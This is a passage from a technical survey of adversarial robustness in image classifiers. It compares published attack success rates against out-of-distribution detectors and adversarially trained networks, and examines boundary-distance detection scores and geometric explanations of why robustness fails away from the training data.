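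How far an attacker must go also depends on factors other than the attack, such as the classifier's architecture and training data. Outlier Exposure missed no unaltered noise images with a wide residual network, but with a DenseNet it missed 99.5% of the Gaussian ones and 85.7% of the uniform ones. When Song and colleagues trained the classifier on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, ODIN missed every noise image. They also applied 22 ordinary corruptions to OOD images. Blurring and geometric changes made the Mahalanobis detector miss about five times as many images from ImageNet and VOC12, but slightly fewer digits and internet photographs.

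*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) also reports that attacks using small changes that preserve an image's content can defeat detectors based on confidence and those based on Mahalanobis distance.

An attacker can also work in the opposite direction and make the system reject a legitimate input. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) shows a very slightly altered picture of a crab whose OOD score moved from the middle of the in-distribution range to the high end of the OOD range. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) treat the two directions as separate attacks and note that methods resisting one often fail against the other. Neither of their definitions includes a target class. An attack that only has to pass the detector is easier than the joint attack, so its distance can be shorter but never longer.

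### What adversarial training did to the detectors

Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with an adversarially trained classifier and the same bound of 8. The joint success rate fell sharply, but the detectors became much worse at detecting ordinary out-of-distribution inputs. The figures below are for ImageNet photographs.

| Detector | Unaltered: missed | Altered: missed | Altered: joint success |
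|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 72.8% | 49.2% | 20.0% |
| Network Agnostophobia | 58.6% | 57.3% | 39.7% |
| Outlier Exposure | 68.6% | 65.6% | 32.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 46.0% | 47.9% | 41.0% |
| Autoencoder | 53.5% | 53.5% | 25.6% |
| Deep-SVDD | 58.6% | 96.7% | 41.5% |

Replacing the ordinary classifier raised ODIN's miss rate on the unaltered photographs from 24.7% to 72.8% and the Mahalanobis detector's from 7.3% to 46.0%. ODIN's miss rate on unaltered Gaussian noise rose even more, from 13.3% to 99.9%. The autoencoder and Deep-SVDD do not use the classifier, so their results on unaltered images stayed the same.

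To find out why, Song and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of the features in each classifier's last convolutional layer. In the ordinary network, CIFAR-10 images formed groups clearly separate from the OOD images. In the adversarially trained network, the two overlapped considerably, which made them harder for the detectors to tell apart.

Song and colleagues count both the lower joint success and the lower miss rates on altered images as improvements, but the improvement in miss rates is doubtful. ODIN missed fewer altered photographs than unaltered ones, because an attack that has difficulty reaching a random target class can leave the classifier less confident than it was on the original. An attacker who cared only about passing ODIN could therefore beat 49.2% by submitting the original. The autoencoder's miss rate on altered photographs fell from 82.5% to 53.5% although the detector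 had not changed, so the attack must have become less effective against the detector because it was also aiming for the target class.

The fall in joint success is better evidence that adversarial training helped, because for many photographs the attack no longer found an input within a distance of 8 that both passed the detector and was classified as the chosen class. Most of this resistance probably came from the classifier, since the detectors had mostly become weaker.

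### Distance to a boundary as a detection score

Later researchers asked whether the distance itself could reveal an OOD input. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, measured how far an image's features lie from the decision boundaries, the surfaces where a classifier's answer changes. They used features from the last layer before the logits, because each class's logit is a linear function of those features, with a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*.

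Let *z* be the features of an image and *k* the class the network predicts. The boundary between *k* and another class *c* is a flat surface on which the two logits are equal, and the distance to it is

$$\tilde{D}(z,c)=\frac{|(w_k-w_c)\cdot z+(b_k-b_c)|}{\|w_k-w_c\|_2}.$$

This is the L2 formula from the earlier linear example, applied to features instead of pixels. The network has already computed the logits, so the formula takes almost no extra time to compute.

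The formula gives the exact distance for the class whose boundary is nearest, but only a lower bound for any other class. Features moving toward "truck" may enter a region where "ship" has the highest logit, and they must then move further before the classifier outputs "truck".

Liu and Qin found that the features of OOD images tend to lie nearer the decision boundaries than those of CIFAR-10 images. They also found that, for both kinds of image, the distance to the boundaries grows as features move away from the average of the training data. To compare images fairly, they averaged this distance over all the other classes and divided it by the distance from the training average. A low score marks an image as OOD. On four OOD collections, this detector missed 31.1% of images on average, compared with 60.8% for plain confidence.

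In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025) replaced the formula with a search for a counterfactual, an input close to the original that the classifier assigns to another class. They searched for one in every other class and averaged the distances, again dividing by the distance from the training average. One search method gave an average score of 0.14 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.07 for images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. A simpler method gave 0.32 and 0.19.

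The simpler method finds the nearest training image in each of the other classes. A training image usually lies some way inside its class, so the distance to it is longer than the distance to the boundary. The scores are also ratios, so an OOD image can score low either because it is near a boundary or because it is far from the training average.

On CIFAR-10, their detector missed 25.8% of OOD images, Liu and Qin's missed 23.8%, and plain confidence missed 31.5%. Liu and Qin's method thus beat plain confidence by about 8 percentage points, compared with about 30 in Liu and Qin's own paper. Both experiments used the same network design and the same four kinds of OOD images, so the advantage seems to depend a good deal on how the particular network was trained. Counterfactual distance did best on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, missing 13.8% compared with 50.5% for the best competing method.

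In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles*, Demirel, Fumero and Locatello (2024) objected to dividing by the distance from the training average. They drew a triangle with corners at that average, the image's features and the nearest point on a boundary. Liu and Qin's ratio for that boundary equals sin θ / sin α, where θ is the angle at the training average and α is the angle at the boundary. They found that α barely differs between CIFAR-10 images and pictures of textures, so it mostly adds noise to the score. They kept only θ, which is smaller for OOD images, and took its largest value over the other classes. Averaged across nine ImageNet networks, their method had the lowest miss rate of the 12 methods compared.

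### Pixels, features and chosen classes

An attacker changes pixels, and a short distance in feature space does not guarantee a short distance in pixels. Suppose a logo's features must move by 3 to reach the target class, and a truck photograph's by 6. If a pixel change of L2 size 1 can move the logo's features by at most 3 but the photograph's by 12, the logo needs a pixel change of at least 1, while the photograph may need only 0.5 even though its features start further from the target class.

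*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRO, which changes an image's pixels in several gradient steps to lower the classifier's confidence and uses the lowest confidence it finds as the score. Confidence fell further for OOD images than for CIFAR-10 images under the same change. This fits the idea that OOD images also lie nearer a decision boundary in pixel space, since confidence has to drop before the classifier's answer can change.

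With an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, PRO lowered the average miss rate from 37.2% with plain confidence to 31.4%, although it raised the rate on handwritten digits from 23.6% to 28.7%. ODIN, which nudges images the other way, missed 63.8% on average. PRO improved detection less on networks with more classes, where confidence on familiar images also fell easily, so there was less difference for the detector to use.

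The four scores also measure distance to different classes:

| Score | Space | Classes it takes into account |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Qin | Features | Average over all other classes |
| Stoica and colleagues | Features in their main tests, with a pixel version | Average over all other classes |
| Demirel and colleagues | Features, as an angle | The other class with the largest angle |
| Chen and colleagues | Pixels | Whichever change lowers confidence most |

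PRO's score is least informative about targeted attacks. An image on which "ship" and "truck" are almost tied is close to one boundary but may be far from the other eight classes, so the tie doesn't help an attacker who wants "frog". The average over classes better reflects an attack with a random target, and the largest angle better reflects an attack aimed at the least-likely class. Even so, reaching a boundary is not enough to pass a detector that requires high confidence.

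The feature-squeezing experiment measured the pixel distance an attacker must cover to reach a chosen class. The distances were shorter from ImageNet photographs than from CIFAR-10 images, which agrees with the boundary studies, but these results cover only a few pairs of datasets.

Detectors that rely on OOD images lying nearer the decision boundaries work well only in some networks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that boundary scores work better when the features of each class cluster tightly and align with the classifier's weights. In convolutional networks, Liu and Qin's detector became more competitive as the OOD images became less like the training data. In vision transformers, other kinds of score mostly performed best. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested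 21 detectors on 56 networks that shared a design but were trained differently, and reported that many detectors work well on networks with ordinary training but get worse when the training changes.

Detectors that score the stability of a network's answer have also had mixed results. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) measured stability under small changes such as added noise. It compared detectors by the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random OOD one, where guessing gives 0.5. With SVHN as the OOD data, the stability detector got 0.841, below the Mahalanobis detector's 0.889. With CIFAR-100, it got 0.844, slightly below the 0.853 for plain confidence.

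An attack can remove the signal that these detectors use. An unaltered logo may lie close to a boundary, but an attacker can keep altering it past the boundary until the model gives the target class high confidence, which puts the logo well inside that class. The same 2026 paper reports how well stability separated ordinary test images attacked with PGD from unaltered ones. The score fell from 0.83 at a bound of 2/255 to 0.73 at 8/255, even though the attack did not take the detector into account. The score for confidence alone fell from 0.370 to 0.023, so at the larger bound the model was almost always more confident on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones.

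An attacker who knows the detector can add its score to the loss, as Song and colleagues did. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* found that ODIN and PRO each resist attacks in one direction but remain vulnerable in the other. PRO lowers confidence, which should partly undo an attack that has raised confidence to make an OOD input look familiar. ODIN is poorly suited to stopping such an attack because it raises confidence further.

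## How near are they in models trained to resist attack?

Adversarial training pushes successful attacks further from every kind of starting point, but by different amounts. Sehwag and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 images that an attack had changed by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. They then attacked it with PGD at three bounds. The table gives the share of attacks that reached a random target class.

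| Starting points | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 1.3% | 22.9% | 65.6% |
| ImageNet | 3.2% | 44.9% | 83.8% |
| VOC12 | 3.5% | 54.9% | 91.0% |
| Internet photographs | 3.6% | 46.3% | 83.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 11.0% | 88.6% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | 1.0% | 5.1% | 11.9% |

Each rate comes from 1,000 images, so chance could move it by up to about 3 percentage points. (The 87.9% quoted earlier for noise comes from another table in the same paper.) Without the defence, the attack succeeded 100% of the time within a bound of 8, so the defence helped with all six kinds of starting point. With it, attacks from photographs still succeeded about twice as often at that bound as attacks from test images, and attacks from noise almost four times as often.

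Sehwag and colleagues summarise the gap as "up to 4×", but the ratio depends heavily on the bound. Attacks from noise succeed more than 8 times as often as attacks from test images at a bound of 1, where both rates are low, but only 1.5 times as often at a bound of 16. Distances give a steadier comparison. If the success rate rises linearly between the measured bounds, half of the attacks succeed within a distance of about 13 from test images, 7 to 9 from photographs, and 4 or 5 from noise. By this rough estimate, a typical successful attack lies about a third as far from noise as from a test image. A stronger attack could only shorten these distances.

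By contrast, attacks that started from handwritten digits failed 88% of the time even at a bound of 16, though the digits are as unfamiliar to a CIFAR-10 network as photographs of mushrooms. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the digits' particular structure is responsible, but did not test this.

### The class that is hardest to reach

Out-of-distribution starting points lose much of their advantage when the attacker targets the least-likely class. At a bound of 8, the attack reached that class from 5.1% of CIFAR-10 test images and 4.9% of ImageNet photographs. It succeeded from about 12% of the VOC12 and internet photographs, 6% or 7% of noise images, and none of the digits. At a bound of 1, it failed from every starting point.

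Doubling the bound to 16 raised the success rate to 48.6% for test images, 53.9% for ImageNet and 74.2% for VOC12. For noise images it rose from about 6% to 100%, so the nearest success that PGD could find for the least-likely class lay between 8 and 16 for almost all of them. Complete success at 16 also makes it less likely that misleading gradients caused the failures at 8. The rate for noise probably jumped so abruptly because the noise images are so alike. They all come from one simple distribution, with a mean of 127 and a standard deviation of 50, so the network may respond to each in nearly the same way, whereas photographs vary much more.

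The few attacks from noise that reached the least-likely class at a bound of 8 had a mean final confidence of 0.39, compared with 0.86 for those that reached random targets. A detector with a modest confidence threshold would have stopped most of these least-likely-class attacks but few of the random-target ones.

### Provable training and logit pairing

Sehwag and colleagues also attacked networks trained with the convex polytope method. For each training image, the outputs the network could produce after a change of up to ε form a set with a complicated shape. The method encloses this set in a larger convex region, where the worst case is much easier to bound, and trains the network to reduce the loss at that worst case. If the correct class still has the highest score there, this certifies that no change within ε can alter the network's answer for that image.

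Adversarial logit pairing, an attempt to make adversarial training work on ImageNet, penalizes differences between the logits for an image and those for its attacked version. The table gives attack success rates with random targets for both methods, and for an adversarially trained MNIST network. Each column heading gives the network's training data and the attack's L∞ bound. For the MNIST networks, pixel values range from 0 to 1.

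| Starting points | MNIST, adversarial training, 0.3 | MNIST, convex polytope, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, convex polytope, 8/255 | ImageNet, logit pairing, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.5% | 0.6% | 3.9% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6% | 67.2% | 15.1% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 97.2% | 72.1% | 23.4% | 99.4% |
| VOC12 | 99.3% | 68.7% | 26.4% | 99.9% |
| Internet photographs | 95.4% | 58.4% | 19.8% | 100% |
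| Gaussian noise | 100% | 79.0% | 29.1% | 48.5% |

The contrast was sharpest for the convex polytope network for MNIST. At the training bound of 0.1, attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time from digits and 72.1% of the time from ImageNet photographs. The certificates are still valid because they cover only the digits they were computed for. The least-likely class was again harder to reach, with attacks succeeding for 27–34% of the photographs and none of the noise images.

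The CIFAR-10 network is hard to compare with the MNIST network, though it looks much more resistant. Sehwag and colleagues trained it to resist changes of 2 out of 255 but attacked it with changes of 8, because training at 8 would have reduced its accuracy on unaltered images to 27.1%. At four times the training bound, the method guarantees nothing even for test images. The network was also only 66.2% accurate and seldom confident. Successful attacks from noise reached a mean confidence of 0.32. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that the low accuracy may explain the low success rates, and they base their case against the method on the MNIST network.

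We can learn little about OOD inputs in particular from logit pairing, because the defence also fails on ordinary images. Attacks on ordinary ImageNet images succeeded 99.4% of the time here, and other researchers had already shown that the defence fails when an attack takes more steps. Unexpectedly, noise was the hardest starting point for this network, though it was the easiest for the other three. No attack from noise reached the least likely of the network's 1,000 classes. The ease of attacking from noise in adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks therefore depends on more than the noise itself.

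### Are these distances small?

Sehwag and colleagues explain their use of distance bounds by saying that successful OOD attacks can be found in "small" balls around their starting points, in both defended and undefended models. The claim holds for undefended CIFAR-10 networks, but whether it holds for defended ones depends on the distance bound used for each result.

The near-total success against the adversarially trained MNIST network required a bound of 0.3. That is about 76 steps out of 255, so a pixel value of 120 may end up anywhere from 44 to 196. A change of this size would be plain to see on any photograph. It is also large compared with the distances between digits. An MNIST image has 784 values, so a corner of the L∞ ball lies at an L2 distance of √784 × 0.3 = 8.4 from the original image, while the median distance from a digit to the most similar digit of another class is below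 9. Researchers use 0.3 for MNIST because its digits are nearly black and white and stay legible under heavier speckle than photographs can tolerate.

The bound of 0.1 for the convex polytope network is about 25 steps out of 255. In the study by Sharif and colleagues described earlier, people still named 79% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly after changes of that size, compared with 91% of unaltered ones. Most photographs would keep their content, though many would look damaged. The 72.1% from ImageNet therefore supports the claim better than the 97.2% at 0.3.

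On CIFAR-10, a bound of 8/255 is small by ordinary standards. When the target class is chosen at random, attacks within that bound succeed for most noise images and roughly half of the photographs, but fail for 95% of the digits. When the target is the least-likely class, they fail for nearly 90% or more of every collection.

### Measuring without a bound

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues published attack distances for 18 CIFAR-10 networks without fixing a bound in advance. One was an ordinary wide residual network that classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and none under attack. The others came from a public robustness leaderboard, and one of the more robust of these classified 71.07% of images correctly under attack at 8/255.

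The distances come from the sampling procedure described earlier, which followed the gradient from uniform noise into a class's confident region, where the class's probability exceeds 0.9. After each step, it clipped pixel values to the range 0 to 1, but it did not otherwise limit how far the image could move from its starting point.

Plain gradient ascent did not always work. For some networks, mostly the more robust ones, Salvatore and colleagues had to add random noise or momentum, which keeps an image moving in the direction of its earlier steps. They never succeeded in two cases, dogs for one robust network and horses for another. They also left out networks that hide their gradients, because sampling from them would have been much slower.

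They estimated the number of dimensions of each region with the participation ratio defined earlier and with the two-nearest-neighbour estimate, which compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a space with many dimensions, these two distances are almost equal. The median ratio of the larger to the smaller is 2^(1/*d*) in *d* dimensions, which is 1.41 for a flat surface, 1.035 for 20 dimensions and 1.0014 for 500. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with *d*. The estimates for the networks were still rising even with a million samples, so they are lower bounds.

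| | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

Both measures fell as robust accuracy rose, although no one had trained these networks to reduce either. Classes within a single network also differed widely: in a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the participation ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. In the network with 71.07% robust accuracy, it was as low as 80 for deer.

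These estimates partly reflect how close the regions lie to the noise from which the samples began. An earlier study that did not start from noise, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), also found very high dimensions for undefended networks. The researchers took a training image from a class other than the target, drew a random flat slice of image space through it, and searched only within that slice for an input the network assigned to the target class. Two flat spaces in 3,072 dimensions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least 3,072, so if a slice of 60 dimensions is usually enough to reach a probability of 50% for the target class, the region behaves as though it had about 3,012 dimensions. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimates for all ten classes were above 3,000 dimensions, and drawing the starting images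 from other distributions made no difference.

That method doesn't fully separate size from distance either. A random slice meets a region more often if the region covers more of the view from the starting image, which it does if it is larger or closer.

Fort and colleagues also found the opposite trend to the 2026 study. Among wide residual networks trained with many different settings, those that were better at handling random noise and corruptions such as blur had higher-dimensional regions. Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli worked on both the 2022 and 2026 papers. Both results can be right, because resisting random corruption differs from resisting an attacker and the two papers define dimension differently. But if so, a low dimension is not a general sign of a robust network.

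Salvatore and colleagues repeated their measurements on ImageNet with a threshold of 0.8 and nine classes. An ordinary network's regions had participation ratios above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, and the ratio again fell as robustness rose. They also tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, counting a similarity of at least 0.6 as a match. The ratio exceeded 135,000 both for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters. Real photographs usually score only about 0.3 against a simple description, so the region for "a photo of a bedroom" probably contains no ordinary photograph of a bedroom. This weakens the comparison with the 20 or so dimensions of real photographs.

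### How far is a squared distance of 600?

Salvatore and colleagues recorded the squared L2 distance between each sample's original noise and the image at which the search stopped. The average squared distance over the ten classes was close to zero for the networks with the highest-dimensional regions and rose to about 600 for those with the lowest-dimensional regions. The networks with the largest distances were also the most robust.

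Squared distances are hard to picture, so the next table compares 600 with some others. The last column shows how much each pixel value would change, on the scale from 0 to 255, if the change were spread evenly.

| From a uniform noise image to … | Squared L2 distance | Change per value |
|---|---|---|
| the furthest point within an L∞ bound of 8/255 | 3.0 | 8 |
| the furthest point within an L∞ bound of 16/255 | 12.1 | 16 |
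| solid mid-grey | 256 | 74 |
| a typical photograph | about 450 | 97 |
| another uniform noise image | 512 | 104 |
| the end of the search, most robust networks | about 600 | 113 |

The figure for a photograph assumes pixel values with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, close to the CIFAR-10 average. Each value then adds 1/12 to the expected squared distance for the variance of the noise and 1/16 for the variance of the photograph, for a total of 3,072 × (1/12 + 1/16) = 448.

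In the most robust networks, the search therefore ended further from its starting point than an unrelated noise image or an ordinary photograph would be. Closer successful images very likely exist. If one of these networks gives at least one typical truck photograph a confidence above 0.9, an attacker could replace the noise with that photograph, at a squared distance of about 450, and the network would classify it as a truck. Robust networks are less confident than that on average, even about real photographs, but it would be surprising if none of the thousands of truck photographs passed 0.9.

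These distances are only upper bounds, and another measurement by Salvatore and colleagues suggests why some are so loose. Their final images had stronger contrast than real photographs at all levels of detail. Salvatore and colleagues attribute this partly to gradient ascent, which tends to push pixel values towards 0 and 1, and partly to the geometry of image space, most of which lies near its corners. Each value pushed to an extreme adds to the distance, whether or not the change was needed to reach the class. The random noise they added for some robust networks would also lengthen the path.

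### When the noise turns into a horse

The sample images cast doubt on whether all of these searches count as attacks. Every image from the ordinary network and from the network with 43.21% robust accuracy looked like noise, whatever class the network assigned it. Salvatore and colleagues could recognise a dog and a horse among the images from the network with 60.04% robust accuracy, and a horse, a dog and a deer at 71.07%, all from classes with a participation ratio of 140 or less. Most samples from the robust networks still looked like noise.

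When an attack turns noise into a picture of a horse, a network that labels it "horse" is correct. For such classes, the measured distance has reached the limit described earlier, the distance to the nearest real picture of the class, and is no longer the distance to an error. The averages for the most robust networks combine these cases with others in which the final image is still meaningless to a person. The nearest mistake may be closer than the average suggests, if the search missed it, or further away, if the network makes no such mistake before the noise looks like a horse.

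The statistics of the images also changed only partly. In natural photographs, most of the variation is in broad shapes and little is in fine detail. Samples from the ordinary network had equal amounts of both, like pure noise, while samples from robust networks were somewhat closer to the natural pattern. But the main directions in which the robust networks' samples varied matched those of real photographs hardly better than chance.

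### Why 3 in one study and 600 in the other?

The two sets of results seem to contradict each other. In 2019, attacks starting from 88.6% of noise images succeeded within an L∞ distance of 8/255, and thus within a squared L2 distance of 3. In 2026, the distance from noise was up to 200 times as great.

Part of the gap comes from comparing squared distances, since a ratio of 200 in squared distance is a ratio of about 14 in distance. The papers also define success differently. Sehwag and colleagues required only that the target class rank first, while Salvatore and colleagues required it to have a probability of 0.9. In the linear example given earlier, the stricter requirement made the distance 5.4 times as long and the squared distance 29 times as large. Neural networks aren't linear, so the example shows only how much a threshold can matter.

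The choice of network matters at least as much. Sehwag and colleagues attacked one network from the early years of adversarial training. Within a bound of 8, successful attacks that started from noise and had random targets reached an average confidence of 0.86, so many of them had probably passed 0.9. Under the 2026 criterion, that network would probably have shown short distances to most classes, like the less robust networks on the leaderboard. The figure of 600 comes from networks at the more robust end of the range, which benefited from several more years of work.

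Two smaller differences also tend to raise the 2026 distances. First, uniform noise is more spread out than the Gaussian noise used in 2019, with a standard deviation of 74 instead of 50, and Song and colleagues found it the harder starting point in their tests of OOD detectors. Second, the 2026 figures average squared distances over every class, so one very distant class can outweigh several near ones. In 2019 the attacker drew a target at random, so one remote class among nine could make only about a ninth of the attacks fail.

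An independent experiment in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) combines features of both studies. It began with uniform noise, as the 2026 study did, but allowed an L∞ change of only 0.03, just under 8/255. The attack could aim for whichever class was easiest. Each network had its own confidence threshold, set so that 99% of its correctly classified test images passed. This removes the unfairness of requiring a confidence of 0.9 from a cautious network.

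The attack got past the threshold for 83.3% of noise images on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and for 72.5% to 78.5% on five adversarially trained ones. On MNIST, with a bound of 0.3, it succeeded every time against all four adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training therefore did very little to move accepted inputs away from uniform noise. But the attacker could not choose the class, so the test measures only how near noise lies to any one of the classes. Some noise images may also have passed without any change.

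The results of Stutz and colleagues make it unlikely that the type of noise explains much of the difference between 2019 and 2026. The difference could still come from the choice of target, the fixed threshold of 0.9, the newer networks or the indirect path of the search, and the published figures don't show how much each contributes. A minimum-norm attack on the 18 leaderboard networks, with a threshold suited to each, would show whether the distance really increased or only looks larger because of the method. Until then, a success within a small bound, which proves that a nearby input exists, is firmer evidence than a long search path, which may have missed a nearer success.

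The studies also disagree about which starting points are nearer. In 2019 noise was much easier to attack than test images. Salvatore and colleagues searched for trucks from both noise and photographs of other classes, and the distances were consistently slightly shorter from the photographs. For the most robust networks, this may be because photographs have lower contrast than noise. Two unrelated photographs with the contrast assumed above lie about 3,072 × (1/16 + 1/16) = 384 apart, compared with about 450 between a photograph and uniform noise. A search that replaces most of the starting image therefore has less distance to cover from a photograph, and the comparison shows little about how the network treats unfamiliar inputs. At a bound of 8/255 most of the starting image remains, so differences between starting points are much more likely to come from the network.

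## Why does resistance around training data not extend to other inputs?

Adversarial training penalises a network only for mistakes close to its training images. Mądry and colleagues' objective takes the worst loss within the distance bound around each labelled image and averages it over images from one distribution. In practice, these images are the training set. CIFAR-10's training set has 50,000 images, each at the centre of a 3,072-dimensional cube of allowed changes, 16 steps wide out of 255. One cube fills at most (16/255)³⁰⁷² of the space of possible images, and all 50,000 together fill less than one part in 10³⁶⁸⁹.

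A logo or a noise image will practically never fall inside one of these cubes. Nearly every CIFAR-10 test image falls outside them too, because two different photographs almost always differ by more than 8 steps in at least one of their 3,072 values. Adversarial training still makes test images harder to attack. The usual explanation, which Sehwag and colleagues give, is that training and test images come from the same distribution, so resistance learned on a large sample of it should carry over to further samples. This explanation doesn't apply to a logo because it comes from a different distribution.

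The training objective barely constrains the network on inputs unlike its training data. A robust network could be rewired so that, for any image unlike a photograph of the ten classes, its answer depends on whether the first pixel value is odd or even. The training loss would stay the same, but changing that value by one step would switch the answer on any logo. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, because the same filters process every image, and some of what they learn from photographs of cats will also apply to photographs of mushrooms. This probably explains why adversarial training roughly halved the success of attacks that started from unrelated photographs. The objective does not reward this benefit, so its size is not guaranteed.

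### Certificates and shortcuts

The convex polytope method, from *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), also gives only local guarantees, because it certifies one example at a time. A researcher could run the same calculation on a logo, but training aimed to make it succeed only around the training images. On the MNIST network trained this way, attacks within the training bound succeeded from most ImageNet photographs, so most of those photographs cannot have a valid certificate at that distance.

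A network can also learn a form of resistance that works only because of how its training images look. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues on randomly corrupted digits, and it did worse than an ordinary network. Its accuracy was 78.2% with Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network, and 27.5% compared with 81.4% with pepper noise, which blackens random pixels. Ford and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the adversarially trained network seems to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either black or white.

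Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual MNIST bound lets an attacker change each pixel by at most 0.3, so a black pixel at 0 can rise only to 0.3 and a white pixel at 1 can fall only to 0.7. Neither crosses the threshold. In a photograph, an attacker can push any pixel between 0.2 and 0.8 to either side of the threshold, and can therefore draw almost any black-and-white pattern over the grey parts. If the MNIST network that Sehwag and colleagues attacked also learned to apply such a threshold, as its training method suggests, that would explain why nearly all attacks starting from photographs succeeded and hardly any starting from digits did.

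### Confidence far from the training data

The overconfidence result by Hein and colleagues follows from the arithmetic of ReLU networks. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is a linear formula that gives class *k* the logit *v*ₖ · *x* + *a*ₖ. There are finitely many patterns, and each applies within a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

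Now multiply an image *x* by a steadily growing factor α. The image moves outwards along a straight line, which cannot leave a convex region and later return to it. Since the number of regions is finite, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the lead of class *k* over class *j* is

$$\alpha\,(v_k-v_j)\cdot x+(a_k-a_j).$$

As α grows, one class's logit lead over every other class grows without limit and its probability approaches 1, unless two classes have identical weights there or *x* produces an exact tie. If the lead over each of nine other classes is 0.5α, the confidence is 0.94 at α = 10 and 0.9996 at α = 20. Dividing the logits by a constant, as the ODIN detector does, only means that α must be larger to reach the same confidence.

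Hein and colleagues scaled up images of uniform noise until their ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. The scaled values no longer formed valid images, but when they were clipped to the range from 0 to 1, the network still had more than 95% confidence in 99.9% of the images. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to full brightness, so a typical result is close to plain white.

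Hein and colleagues also proved that the radial basis function networks mentioned earlier become unsure far from their training data, so a lack of training data does not force a classifier to be confident. The ReLU theorem therefore explains why common networks have no built-in tendency to become unsure about unfamiliar inputs. It does not explain why a *small* change can produce a *chosen* class, because scaling moves the image a long way and does not let the attacker choose the class.

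Noise was the easiest starting point for attacks on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and overconfidence doesn't explain this either. Before any attack, the network's mean confidence was 0.52 on Gaussian noise, about 0.75 on unrelated photographs and 0.93 on test images. Its low confidence on noise may partly explain why noise was easy to attack, because when the leading class has only a small lead, an attacker can overturn it with a smaller change.

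### An ellipsoid in image space

Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation in which the confident region of each class extends in so many dimensions that every image lies near it. To relate dimension to distance, they model the region as a filled ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's centre and the starting point are uniformly random images. *D* is the number of values in an image (3,072 for CIFAR-10), *d* is the number of dimensions in which the ellipsoid extends, and *R* is the root mean square of its *d* half-widths.

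Each value of a uniformly random image has a variance of 1/12, so the difference between the starting point and the centre has a variance of 1/6 in every direction. Split this difference into two parts. The ellipsoid has no width in *D* − *d* of the directions, so the attacker must cover the whole difference there, and its expected square is (*D* − *d*)/6. In the other *d* directions, the starting point lies about √(*d*/6) from the centre, with little variation when *d* is large. Treating the ellipsoid as a ball of radius *R*, the attacker has to cover only the part of this distance that exceeds *R*. Adding the two squared distances gives

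$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{distance}^2\big]\;\approx\;\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\!\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}}-R\right)^{2}.$$

Salvatore and colleagues drew the half-widths uniformly between 6 and 30, which gives the full-dimensional ellipsoid roughly the volume they estimated for an ordinary network's region. *R* is then about 19.3. For *d* = 20, close to the dimension of real photographs of one class, the first term is 3,052/6 ≈ 509 and the second is zero. For *d* = 3,060, close to the dimension of an ordinary network's region, the first term falls to 2 and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)² ≈ 11, for a total of about 13.

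The formula gives distances that are too low when the number of dimensions is high. With all 3,072 dimensions it gives about 11, but the simulation by Salvatore and colleagues gives about 50, and solving directly for the nearest point on the ellipsoid gives 52. Unlike the ball, the ellipsoid is much narrower in some directions than in others, and most of the remaining distance lies along the narrow ones. The broad trend still holds, since 50 is a tenth of 500.

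But a high-dimensional region is close only if it is also wide. A full-dimensional ball with a radius of 1 would lie at a squared distance of about 468, hardly closer than the 20-dimensional ellipsoid. Even a squared distance of 50 is far too large to explain the attacks on undefended networks, which succeed within an L∞ bound of 8/255 and so within a squared L2 distance of 3. The real regions must come closer to most images than an ellipsoid of similar volume would, probably because their shapes are irregular.

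The model cannot produce a squared distance above *D*/6 = 512, so it does not explain the figure of about 600 measured in the most robust networks. It also places every starting point at random in the cube of possible images, so it does not explain why a robust network resists attacks that start from test images better than attacks that start from unrelated photographs.

### How close is a class to Gaussian noise?

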